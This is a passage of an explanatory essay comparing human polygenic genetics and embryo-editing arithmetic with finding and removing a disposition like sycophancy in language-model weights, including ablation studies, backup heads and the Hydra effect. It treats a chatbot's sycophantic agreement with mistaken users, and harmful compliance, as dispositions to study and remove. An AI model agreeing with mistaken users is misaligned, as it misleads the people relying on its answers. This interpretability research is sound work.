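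Researchers have built much larger populations of image models. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes about 65,000 fine-tuned copies of one image generator, each trained to depict a different person. It represents each copy by 100,000 numbers, reduces these to 1,000 combinations, and relates the combinations to labels such as male or female. This gives a direction in the weights for each label, and moving a copy's weights along that direction changes the person's appearance. The method goes further than a GWAS because it tests the association by changing the weights. But each direction combines a great many weights, so the method does not show how many separate causes a trait has.

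Several other studies use LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that researchers train while leaving the original model unchanged. *W2T* (2026) reads attributes of the training images from the adapters' weights alone, and *Adapters as Data* (2026) edits adapters along fitted directions. For language models, *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that the adapters' weights contain information about whether a model will comply with harmful requests. No study seems to have tested every weight for an association with a disposition such as sycophancy across many language models.

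Such a study might have to be enormous. If a weight accounts for a share q of the variation in the disposition, the number of models needed for an even chance of passing the genome-wide threshold is roughly

N = 30/q

The study would need 30,000 models if a thousand weights each accounted for a thousandth of the variation, and 30 million if a million weights shared it equally.

### Positions that do not correspond

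A GWAS also depends on a given site in the genome being the same site in everyone. Separately trained networks have no shared positions, so neuron 500 in one model may do something different from neuron 500 in another. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. There are 3,072! ways to order the neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small, a number with more than 9,000 digits, and training doesn't favor any of them. *MLDS* (2021), which presents a collection of thousands of trained networks, notes that two networks trained in the same way on the same data can perform similarly but have vastly different weights.

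Huster and colleagues ran into this difficulty. Their basic detector did little better than guessing on models that had started from different random weights. It did far better when they sorted the weights in each block by size, so that the thousandth entry was the thousandth smallest weight instead of the weight in a particular place. But sorting discards most of the information about which weight is which, so an engineer could not use the resulting score to decide what to edit.

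Fine-tuned copies of one model are the exception, because they inherit their positions from the original. Sorting made the detector slightly worse on such copies, probably because it destroyed useful information about position. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) found that 3,360 adapters for image models clustered by artistic style, and attributed this partly to their common starting point. Separately trained networks can also be compared. According to *Hyper-Representations* (2024), matching up their neurons generally strengthens the link between similar weights and similar behaviour.

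The exception may be enough for many practical purposes, since companies often fine-tune several chatbots from one base model. However, the copies all start with everything the base model learned in pretraining. If sycophancy comes mainly from pretraining, its causes will vary little between copies, and a GWAS of the copies will mostly miss them, just as a study of human differences misses the genes for having two arms.

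### Genes build a brain, while weights do the computing

Genes influence behaviour indirectly. They affect which proteins cells make, the proteins affect how a brain develops, and the brain then changes with experience. In *A Gene for*, the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler (2006) illustrates this with a jumbo jet. If someone removes a length of hydraulic cable between the cockpit and the wing flaps, the plane can't take off, but most people would hesitate to call the cable "a cable for flying". He expects the causal path from a gene to schizophrenia to be far longer than the one from the cable to take-off.

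A weight sets the strength of a connection, and the network uses it every time it computes an answer. A weight is therefore more like a synapse than a gene. A synapse is a connection between nerve cells, and its strength can change with experience. The nearest equivalent of a genome might be the program that sets up and trains the network. If so, neurology may be a better guide than genetics, and ablating attention heads is more like studying patients with brain damage than studying their DNA.

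Evolution is another difference between genes and neural networks. In *A Note From Hyman on the Genetic Complexity of Psychiatric Disorders*, the psychiatrist Steven Hyman explains that variants which greatly raise the risk of an early-onset disorder stay rare because carriers have fewer children. He cites a study in which men with schizophrenia had about 20% as many children as their unaffected siblings. Variants with tiny effects are not selected against in this way and can become common. His exception is APOE4, a common variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, which usually begins after people have had their children. Kendler puts APOE4's odds ratio at about 3, compared with an average of 1.06 for the common schizophrenia loci.

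Effects in psychiatric genetics are small partly because natural selection removes variants with large harmful effects, a process with no obvious equivalent in a network. If agreeing with mistaken users does not increase a network's error, training does not select against a weight that strongly promotes such agreement. The genetic findings alone give little reason to expect small effects in networks, so the evidence has to come from experiments on networks.

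Defenders of the comparison can answer that the liability model describes the way many contributions combine, whether they come from genes, synapses or weights, and does not require causes to be close to their effects. In *From genotypes to organisms*, Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020) make a related distinction between a genome's "generative" properties, which concern how genes produce an organism, and its "variational" properties, which concern how changes in the genes change the organism. Weights and genes work very differently, but researchers can still ask how many changes to either one matter, how large their effects are and how far those effects add up.

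### What engineers can do and geneticists can't

Many methods in human genetics exist because geneticists can't run the obvious experiments. *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics* (Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial, 2021) lists sixteen problems. Some arise in any GWAS, from differences in ancestry and from neighbouring variants. Another is that a parent's genes may affect a child through upbringing. Geneticists have few experimentally confirmed causal variants to check their statistical methods against.

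These problems differ for an engineer, who can read every weight, change one while leaving the rest alone, and run the original and edited models on the same prompts. Lewontin thought geneticists should study the "norm of reaction", a table of how each genotype turns out in each environment. He considered this impossible for complex human traits because nobody can test the same human genotype in several environments. Researchers can do this with fruit flies, and he showed that the ranking of genetic strains by survival changed with the temperature.

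The engineer can make such a table for her chatbot in an afternoon. *Model Medicine* (2026) uses genetics in roughly this way. It proposes a "behavioral genetics" of AI in which a model's weights as a whole correspond to the genotype, and its instructions and the setting it runs in correspond to the environment. This version of the comparison needs no assumption about how many weights cause a behaviour.

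But complete access has not made networks easy to understand. Testing neurons one at a time in GPT-2 small takes 36,864 ablations, but testing every pair takes about 679 million, and testing every group of three takes more than eight trillion. If the important effects appear only in combination, engineers will have to sample, estimate and guard against chance findings, as geneticists do. They would still have a large advantage over geneticists in checking candidates, but a smaller one in finding them.

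### How much a long list of causes explains

Even if researchers proved that sycophancy depends on a million weights, they might still understand little about it. Turkheimer calls a genetic explanation weak if it shows only that genetic differences between people correlate with differences in a trait, and strong if it identifies a specific genetic mechanism, such as the HTT mutation that causes Huntington's disease. A strong explanation can involve many genes, provided that researchers can trace their effects.

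Turkheimer's favourite example of the weak kind is divorce. Divorce is heritable, so a large enough GWAS will find variants associated with it, but he does not expect anyone to take a genetic test to understand their marital problems. He sees many tiny, changeable associations as a sign that researchers are studying a complex problem at the wrong level.

The same objection may apply even more strongly to neural networks. Whatever a chatbot has learned is in its weights, so saying that its dispositions depend on them is almost a truism. A good explanation of sycophancy might instead describe what the model represents about the user, or which answers people rewarded during training.

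Kendler proposes five criteria for when it is right to call something "a gene for" a disorder. He concluded that the genes associated with psychiatric disorders fail all five, though he was less sure about some than others. The last column of the table applies the same criteria to the engineer's component.

| Criterion | Kendler's assessment of psychiatric genes | What would count as "a component for sycophancy" |
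|---|---|---|
| Strength | Odds ratios mostly between 1.1 and 1.6, against roughly 100 or more for a single-gene disease | Removing it greatly reduces sycophancy |
| Specificity | Many genes probably affect several disorders | Other behaviour survives its removal |
| Independence from circumstances | Effects often seem to depend on the environment | It has the same effect across prompts and whatever other components are doing |
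| Closeness | A long and mostly unknown chain of causes | Few steps, or well-understood ones, lead from it to the answer |
| Level | Genes probably act on more basic processes | It serves agreement itself, not something more general |

To illustrate the last criterion, Kendler imagines a gene defect that causes intellectual disability so severe that the person never learns to speak. That does not make it a gene for language, and by the same reasoning, a super weight is not a component for sycophancy. He also imagines a gene for perfect pitch whose carriers tend to enjoy Mozart. Similarly, the engineer may find a component that tracks how confident the user sounds. It would affect sycophancy, but calling it a sycophancy component would misdescribe what it does.

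The six neurons that govern the word after "an" have a strong and specific effect. Changing the neurons linked to hallucination is less specific because it affects several kinds of behaviour at once.

Turkheimer's argument has limits. He placed schizophrenia somewhere between Huntington's disease and divorce, and made no firm prediction about it. Some later evidence supports his view. The five genetic factors behind fourteen psychiatric disorders group them much as a psychiatrist might, and he had argued that the structure of genetic risk usually mirrors the structure of the traits themselves. But a weak explanation can still be useful. If the engineer knew that sycophancy had a million small causes, she would stop looking for a single weight to delete, even if she understood the disposition no better.

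### What the comparison has been good for

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander draws a more hopeful lesson from genetics in Slate Star Codex's *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life*. He argues that the field recovered from its candidate-gene years by giving up on a shortcut and measuring everything. The genome's three billion positions are a daunting number, but they limit how much there is to measure. He suggests that other slow-moving fields may also have more causes than their researchers expect, and should build models that combine many of them. He writes about psychiatry and economics, not neural networks, but a network also has a finite number of weights.

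Alexander adds that it is possible to predict something without understanding it. A Martian could learn to predict which people have big houses, sports cars and designer clothes without realising that these people are rich. Similarly, a score built from a million weights might predict sycophancy without explaining it.

Manrubia and colleagues suggested in 2020 that biologists could learn from neural networks. They observed that engineers paid little attention to the particular values of the weights and concentrated on the process that produces them. Biologists might similarly learn how whole organisms vary by studying the evolutionary processes that shaped them, without first tracing what every gene does. This argument does not show that dispositions are polygenic or support searching through individual weights.

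The most concrete use so far is Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025). The researchers simulated 10,000 organisms with 64 genetic sites and five traits, and trained a small network to predict the traits from the sites. Each site had the value −1 or 1 and interacted with at most one other. If P is the trait, xᵢ and xⱼ are two interacting sites, βᵢ is the separate effect of the first, and βᵢⱼ is the strength of their interaction, then

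sensitivity of P to xᵢ = βᵢ + βᵢⱼxⱼ

When both versions of each site are equally common, the average sensitivity across organisms is βᵢ and its variance is βᵢⱼ². The researchers calculated these sensitivities from the trained network and compared them with the true values. The separate effects matched very closely, and the interactions matched well, although the method somewhat underestimated their size. The main test was deliberately easy, since both versions of every site were equally common and there was no environmental noise.

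The "sites" here are the network's inputs, not its weights, so Arcadia Science did not show that the network itself resembles a genome. But the same arithmetic would work if xᵢ recorded whether a component was on or off. The sensitivity to one attention head would then depend on whether another was on if the two were redundant, but not if they made small independent contributions.

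## How many edits it takes to remove a disposition with many causes

Even when a disposition has thousands of causes, editing a few of them may have a large effect. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, modelled this for schizophrenia, one of the most polygenic disorders known. They estimated that changing ten well-chosen variants in an embryo would reduce the lifetime risk from 1% to 0.1%.

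### Ten edits to a genome

Nobody can make such edits safely today. Visscher and colleagues think it may become technically possible to edit tens or hundreds of variants at once in about 30 years, and they wanted the ethical debate to start from numbers. They took the loci that had passed the genome-wide threshold for each of five diseases and assumed that the variants found there were the causal ones. Then they imagined replacing every copy of the risk allele with the protective version. The formula in *Heritable polygenic editing* extends the liability-threshold model:

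risk after editing = 1 − Φ(T + 2p₁β₁ + 2p₂β₂ + … + 2pₘβₘ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z, T is the threshold, pᵢ is the frequency of risk allele i, and βᵢ is the effect of one copy on liability. The average person carries 2pᵢ copies of allele i, so removing them lowers average liability by 2pᵢβᵢ. Lowering everyone's liability has the same effect on risk as raising the threshold, so the terms are added to T.

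The table gives the model's results for ten edits. The last two columns convert the percentages into standard deviations of liability. These values are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

| Disease | Lifetime risk before | Lifetime risk after ten edits | Equivalent change in threshold | Shift in liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 15% | 9% | 1.04 to 1.34 | 0.30 |
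| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% | 2.33 to 3.09 | 0.76 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | just under 0.6% | 1.64 to 2.51 | 0.87 |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% | 1.55 to 3.09 | 1.54 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% | 1.28 to 2.88 | 1.60 |

Depression responds least, partly because its ten variants shift liability by only 0.30, compared with 0.76 for the ten schizophrenia variants, and partly because it is much more common. A shift of 0.30 would cut the risk of schizophrenia by more than half, from 1% to 0.43%, but it cuts the risk of depression by only two fifths. Even with a shift of 0.76, depression would still affect 3.6% of people.

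### Why so few edits can do so much

Because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its ends, the same reduction in liability prevents a larger share of cases when a disorder is rarer. Lowering liability by a tenth of a standard deviation prevents about 24% of cases when the disorder affects 1% of people, 15% when it affects 15% of people, and 8% when it affects half of them.

The choice of variants matters just as much. Visscher and colleagues ranked the loci by effect size multiplied by the frequency of the undesirable allele, which favours risk alleles that nearly everyone carries. A GWAS gives such alleles little credit, just as it misses the genes for having two arms. Compare four invented variants, each with an effect of 0.04 per copy (an odds ratio of about 1.11 for schizophrenia):

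| Frequency of the risk allele | Variation in liability explained, 2p(1 − p)β² | Average shift from editing it, 2pβ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015% | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.080% | 0.040 |
| 95% | 0.015% | 0.076 |
| 99% | 0.003% | 0.079 |

The variants at 5% and 95% explain the same amount of variation, but editing the one at 95% lowers average liability 19 times as much. Ten variants like it would together explain only 0.15% of the variation in liability. Editing all ten would lower average liability by 0.76 standard deviations, enough to reduce the risk of schizophrenia from 1% to 0.1%. So a variant can explain very little about who develops schizophrenia and still be a good target for editing.

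The paper's most striking prediction is that editing only five loci would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. The protective variants are rare, so nearly everyone has two copies of the cholesterol-raising version.

Edits also all push in the same direction, whereas each person inherits a mixture of helpful and harmful alleles whose effects largely cancel out. Visscher and colleagues put the chance of a person naturally carrying ten protective alleles against Alzheimer's disease at one in two billion. They also mention a height score, built from about 12,000 loci, with a standard deviation of around 4 cm. If these loci had equal effects and both versions of each were equally common, one allele would add about half a millimetre. A person given the taller version at every locus would then be about six metres taller than average. The effects would stop adding up this way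 long before that, but the example shows how much larger the potential change is than the variation normally seen between people.

### What the model assumes

The model depends on doctors knowing which variants are causal, and for most loci nobody knows. In one calculation for coronary artery disease, ten correct edits reduced the risk 32.2-fold, but the reduction was only 9.5-fold if the two highest-ranked variants had no effect. (The 32.2-fold figure does not match the fall from 6% to 0.1% given elsewhere in the paper, which would be about 60-fold.) Losing those two variants removes about 30% of the shift on the liability scale, but the loss looks much worse when measured in cases of disease because the tail of the liability distribution is steep.

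The model also assumes that effects add up, within each locus and between loci. To allow for non-additive effects or a changed environment, Visscher and colleagues multiplied the whole shift by a number r between 0 and 1. With r = 0.5, the ten edits for schizophrenia would lower the risk to 0.34% instead of 0.1%. They consider additivity a reasonable starting point because most genetic variation in human studies and breeding experiments is additive, but rare harmful combinations could easily have gone undetected.

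Finally, the headline figures leave out harmful side effects. An edit may hit the wrong place in the genome or alter another trait. According to *Pleiotropic shared heritability quantifies the shared genetic variance of common diseases*, about half of the heritability that common variants explain for common diseases is shared with other diseases or traits. The risk of serious damage also grows with the number of edits. If each edit had an independent 2% chance of causing such damage, the overall chance would be 18% for ten edits and 55% for forty. Visscher and colleagues lean towards editing only a few variants, though they think there are too many unknowns for a firm conclusion.

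In *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven*, a reply *Nature* published alongside the paper, Carmi, Greely and Mitchell (2025) argued that the technology involves considerable risk and uncertain benefits. Later experiments support them on safety. In September 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli reported editing only three genes with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA and is gentler than earlier methods. According to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, the intended edit sometimes succeeded in every cell of an embryo, but the editor also occasionally caused large deletions and made other changes that differed from cell to cell. Egli concluded that doctors can't currently use the technique safely.

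These objections rule out trying the procedure on people now. They weaken the arithmetic less, and the arithmetic is what matters for networks. If an edit ruins a chatbot, an engineer can go back to a saved copy.

### How far a patient is from the threshold

The figures so far are for the average embryo, which would probably never have developed schizophrenia anyway. The engineer's chatbot already has the disposition she wants to remove, so a better comparison is a person whose liability is past the threshold. Removing one common risk allele from such a person lowers their liability by about 0.022, which usually leaves them past it.

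In the liability model, the average person with schizophrenia has a liability of 2.67, which is 0.34 standard deviations above the threshold. Removing 16 risk alleles with an effect of 0.022 each would bring that person below it. But 0.022 is the average effect of the 287 loci that geneticists have identified, and most of the estimated 9,600 causal variants have weaker effects. If all 9,600 explained equal amounts of variation and every risk allele had a frequency of 50%, each copy would add about 0.0067, and 51 copies would have to be removed. That is about 0.5% of the roughly 9,600 risk copies the average person would carry. A patient one standard deviation above the threshold would need about 150 removed.

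This is a thought experiment about a different genome from conception onwards, since changing the alleles of an adult would not undo the development of the brain. It does show what the number of edits depends on:

edits needed ≈ distance past the threshold ÷ average effect of the edits chosen

The total number of causes does not appear in this formula and matters only indirectly, because when there are very many causes, each tends to have a small effect. Whether that effect is too small to be useful depends on how large a change is needed.

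### Two invented networks

The same reasoning applies to the margin of a language model. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a chatbot has a margin of 2 in favour of agreeing with a mistaken user, and that its probability of agreeing is 1/(1 + e⁻ᴹ), where M is the margin. In the even network, the margin consists of 200 contributions of 0.01. In the uneven network, one component contributes 1 and another hundred contribute 0.01 each. Before any deletion, both chatbots agree with a probability of 0.881. The engineer now deletes components, starting with the largest:

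| Components deleted | Probability of agreeing, even network | Probability of agreeing, uneven network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 0.870 | 0.713 |
| 100 | 0.731 | 0.502 |

Deleting one large component of the uneven network lowers the probability as much as deleting a hundred components of the even one. But if the engineer deleted a component of the uneven network at random, it would almost certainly be a small one. The probability would fall to 0.880, and she could not tell from that whether her network was even or uneven.

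Finding the large component would not solve her problem either, because the chatbot's margin would still be 1 and it would still agree with mistaken users nearly three times out of four. Deleting components can never bring the probability of agreement below 0.5 in either network, since no component pushes towards disagreement.

The table also assumes that effects add. If the remaining components made up for half of every loss, a hundred deletions in the even network would leave the probability at 0.818 instead of 0.731.

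### The effective number of components

A plain count would put 200 components in the even network and 101 in the uneven one, which misses the main difference between them. The effective number of components takes account of how unequal the contributions are:

effective number = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)² ÷ (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)

For the even network this is 2² ÷ 0.02 = 200, the same as the plain count. For the uneven network it is 2² ÷ 1.01, or about 4. Squaring gives large contributions more weight in the denominator, so one dominant component lowers the number no matter how many small ones there are.

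The formula has a long history in genetics. Zeng (1992), in *Correcting the Bias of Wright's Estimates of the Number of Genes*, traces it to a method that Sewall Wright devised and William Castle published in 1921. Wright wanted to estimate the number of genes behind a difference between two inbred lines, such as plants with large fruit and plants with small fruit, at a time when nobody could observe the genes themselves. He proposed crossing the lines, breeding the offspring with one another, and measuring how much the grandchildren varied. If one gene caused the whole difference, a quarter of the grandchildren would have fruit as large as one original line and a quarter as small as the other. If a hundred genes did, almost all of the grandchildren would be close to the middle. Wright's estimate was

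number of genes = (difference between the lines)² ÷ (8 × genetic variance among the grandchildren)

When the genes are inherited independently, their effects add together, and one line has all the alleles that increase the trait, this estimate reduces to the square of the summed effects divided by the sum of the squared effects. It equals the true number of genes only if all the effects are the same size. Otherwise it is too low, so geneticists came to call it the "effective" or "minimum" number. Zeng concluded from experiments on fruit fly bristles and theoretical work that, for many traits, unequal effects alone probably make the estimate too low by a factor of about three or more.

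*Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection* (O'Connor, Schoech and colleagues, 2019) uses a related measure for modern GWAS data. In one of its examples, 100 variants affect a trait. Four of them account for a sixth of the heritability each, and the other 96 share the remaining third, so the effective number is about 9. Another example is severe developmental disorders that come mostly from damaging mutations in one or a few genes, although thousands of common variants also have a small influence. Such a disorder might have 10,000 causal variants but an effective number of about 10. Schizophrenia is extremely polygenic by either measure.

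O'Connor and colleagues weight each variant by the heritability it explains, so a risk allele that nearly everyone carries gets almost no weight, even if editing it would be very effective. They conclude that, for most complex traits, a GWAS of common variants often doesn't highlight the genes that matter most biologically. An engineer who wants to predict the effects of her edits should therefore look at how much each component contributes to the margin within her own chatbot, not how much of the difference between chatbots it explains.

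The toxicity experiment on Llama gives a rough idea of the scale in a real network. On average, each of the 256 most toxic neurons had about 35 times the effect of each of the 239,460 neurons that shifted against toxicity. If effects were equal within each group, the effective number would be around 110,000. The effects surely varied within the groups, so the true figure is lower, perhaps by a lot. The figure also covers only the change that preference training made, not every cause of the model's toxicity.

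The effective number measures how unevenly the margin is divided but not how far the margin is from zero, so it isn't the number of deletions required. In the uneven network, the effective number is about 4, but deleting the four largest components still leaves the probability of agreeing at 0.725.

### Contributions that pull in opposite directions

Every component in the two invented networks favours agreement. Real networks are unlikely to be so one-sided, since nearly half of the neurons in the toxicity experiments shifted the wrong way.

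In a hypothetical third network, 100 components contribute 0.11 each and another 100 contribute −0.09 each. The margin is 11 − 9 = 2, the same as before, so the chatbot still agrees with a probability of 0.881. Deleting one positive component lowers this to 0.869, which the engineer would probably not notice. Deleting 19 of them makes the margin negative, and deleting 36 lowers the probability to 0.12. In the even network, which also had 200 components but all of equal size, deleting 100 lowered the probability only to 0.731.

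The third network differs in that its margin is a small gap between two large totals, like that of the patient who has thousands of risk alleles but is only 51 alleles past the threshold. A modest number of edits can therefore remove a disposition with many small causes, if the engineer knows which components push toward it and which push against it. If she deleted 19 of the 200 components at random, the margin would fall by only 0.19 on average, and about a third of the time it would rise.

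Opposing contributions also distort the effective number. The third network has 200 components of about equal size. The formula gives it an effective number of 2 when the signs are included and 198 when they are ignored. An engineer who reports an effective number should state how she treated components that oppose the behaviour.

### Rare disorders and entrenched dispositions

The ten edits for schizophrenia have such a large effect partly because schizophrenia is rare. Most people are well below the threshold, and most of the few who exceed it do so only slightly. By contrast, when a chatbot shows a disposition in nearly every relevant conversation, most of those conversations are well above the threshold.

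We can compare the two by treating prompts as the population instead of people. Each prompt gives the chatbot a different margin. We assume that these margins follow a bell curve and that the chatbot always chooses the answer with the higher score. The share of prompts on which it agrees with a mistaken user then corresponds to the prevalence of a disorder. The table shows the effect of lowering every margin by 0.76 standard deviations, the size of the shift from the ten schizophrenia edits.

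| Share of people or prompts affected before | Share affected after the same shift |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 99% | 94% |

A shift that nearly eliminates a rare behaviour would barely reduce one that appears 99% of the time. The engineer would need a shift six times as large, 4.65 standard deviations, to bring the 99% down to 1%. In *Quantifying the Potential for Future Gene Therapy to Lower Lifetime Risk*, Oliynyk (2019) similarly found by simulation that, among diseases of old age, those with the highest lifetime risk were the ones whose risk was hardest to lower. The simulation used a model in which risks multiply, rather than a threshold model.

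An extreme disposition may be more likely than a moderate one to have a large cause worth looking for. For example, mutations in the human gene ACAN usually result in short stature, according to *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits*. Similarly, a chatbot might agree with everything because of one dominant component, or equally because of thousands of small ones that happen to have effects in the same direction.

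Engineers can also make stronger changes than deletion. If effects add, deleting a component that contributes 0.01 can lower the margin by at most 0.01, but reversing and amplifying its output could lower it much further. Similarly, in genetics, the common variant near BCL11A, the gene from the sickle cell experiment in mice, has only a modest effect on fetal haemoglobin, but Visscher and colleagues note that editing patients' blood-forming cells to target the same gene produces large changes. They add that this approach requires more biological knowledge than a list of causal variants provides, because researchers must work out what the gene does before deciding how to change it.

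## When removing a part changes little: small cause or compensation

When the engineer deleted components from her invented chatbots, the remaining components mostly contributed as before. In a real network, a deletion can change what later components do. If deleting a component barely changes the margin, there are at least three possible explanations. The component may contribute little. Another component may be able to do the same work. Or a later component may have been partly cancelling the deleted one's effect, and now has nothing to cancel.

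Suppose A and B are two components of a network, with A earlier. If both are small causes, each adds 0.05 to the margin. If each can substitute for the other, either one alone adds 1.0, and both together also add 1.0. If B partly cancels A, then A adds 1.0 and B removes 0.6 of that, so together they add 0.4.

| Explanation | Loss from deleting A | Loss from deleting B | Loss from deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|
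| Both are small causes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Each is a spare for the other | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B partly cancels A | 0.4 | −0.6 (the margin rises) | 0.4 |

In the last case, the engineer could read A's contribution directly from the margin and get 1.0, or delete A and get 0.4. Both figures are correct, because deleting A from the intact chatbot lowers the margin by 0.4, but would lower it by 1.0 if B were already gone.

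Her next step depends on the explanation. If A is a small cause, she needs to delete many more components like it. If B is a spare, she has to find it and delete both. If B was cancelling A, deleting A has already removed everything the pair contributed, and deleting B as well would not help.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found three attention heads, which they called name movers, that attend to "Mary" and raise its score as the next word. When they ablated these heads, the model still usually chose the right name, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, raised its score more than before.

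Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that compensation can occur without dropout. They studied a seven-billion-weight language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that had been trained without it. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a certain player plays, and replaced the output of one layer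 at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred answer with the fall in that score after the ablation. In most layers the fall was smaller than the contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose information they may need. For example, when they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the rest of the network made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

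The late layers of neurons normally lower the score of the answer the model is about to give, but they lowered it less after an ablation. This reduced opposition accounted for almost all of the recovery when McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 23 of 32. Self-repair, the general term for such recovery, therefore includes both spare components taking over and opposing components lowering the score less.

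### An irregular effect with several sources

These experiments used narrow tasks, and the Chinchilla study ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single attention heads in several models while the models read ordinary text. They measured self-repair on each token as follows:

self-repair = change in the score of the correct token − change in the head's direct contribution

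If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found some self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the rest of the network overcompensated, and the model predicted the token better without the head. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

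One of the mechanisms Rushing and Nanda identified partly compensates for a deleted head without any other component taking over its work. Before a model turns its final list of activations into scores, it divides the list by a measure of its overall size. Deleting a head usually reduces that size, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Suppose a score of 3.0 includes 0.5 from one head. Deleting the head leaves 2.5, but if the size also falls by 4%, the score becomes 2.5 ÷ 0.96, or about 2.6. As a rough estimate, Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution.

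They also found neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's output and cancel less when the head is removed. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but they differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Rushing and Nanda also speculated that backups exist because each layer corrects errors that remain in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. A later head would then raise the score of "Mary" only if no earlier head had already done so. In support, they note that the backup name movers in GPT-2 also move names in ordinary text without any ablation, so "backup" may be a misleading name. But they had the impression that networks do not compensate for the loss of induction heads, which copy repeated text. This is hard to reconcile with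 the copying experiment in GPT-2-medium, where removing the five best-known induction heads did little damage.

### Turning the signal down by degrees

McGrath and colleagues described two simple rules that would both hide a deletion completely. Let x be what the first component writes, and u its normal value. Under the first rule, a later component writes −x. Under the second, it writes nothing when x equals u, and u otherwise. If an engineer sets x to zero, the two components' total stays the same under either rule. She could tell the rules apart by setting x to u/2. The later component would then write −u/2 under the first rule and u under the second.

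Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, with seven to nine billion weights each, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, as in "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome". The margin was the score of the right verdict minus the score of the wrong one.

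In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons with a large effect on the verdict. When they gave the core neurons the activations they have on the partner statement, the margin fell by between 52.7% (Llama) and 56.6% (Mistral). Swapping an activation both removes evidence for the right verdict and adds evidence for the wrong one, so swapping every activation in the model would reverse the margin, a fall of 200%. They describe the core as carrying more than half of the effect, but if effects add, it supplies about 26–28% of the margin, which is still a large share for one or two neurons out of several hundred thousand.

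They then varied the core's signal by degrees. If a is a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner, they set it to

(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

The dose λ sets the neuron's activation. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal activation, and at λ = −1 it has the activation from the partner statement. At λ = 0 it has the average of these two activations, which carries no information about which statement the model was given.

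At each dose, they measured how much some other part r of the network contributed to the verdict. To do this, they gave r the activation it has on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin fell. They call this fall E. It is positive if the part supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. They propose that

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ (gamma) is how strongly the part responds to the core. If γ is positive, the part reinforces the core's signal, and they call it a relay. If γ is negative, they call it a counterweight.

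For one neuron near the end of Mistral, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40. The formula gives a contribution of −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the core's signal is removed and about 0 when the signal is reversed. The measured values were −0.76 in the intact model and 0.04 with the signal reversed. The neuron follows the same rule throughout, so removing the core's signal would raise its contribution by 0.4 because there is less signal to oppose. Someone who saw that rise might wrongly think the neuron had changed its behavior to make up for the loss.

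Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 parts downstream of the core, most of them single neurons. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of these, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed significance.

To test the formula, they fitted it at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then ran the experiment at λ = ½ and −½ without refitting. The typical prediction was off by 9% of the range over which the part's contribution varied. The fitted lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model. The size of γ could also be partly predicted from the weights alone, because parts whose input weights lined up closely with the core's output tended to respond more strongly, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. However, they could not tell from the weights whether a part would be a counterweight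 or a relay.

### The backup heads again

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, using two of the name movers as the core. Ten heads known to matter for the task are in later layers, where a change to the core can affect them. Seven of these responded roughly linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest had a γ of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. Other researchers had already found that this head lowers the score of whichever name the model is about to output.

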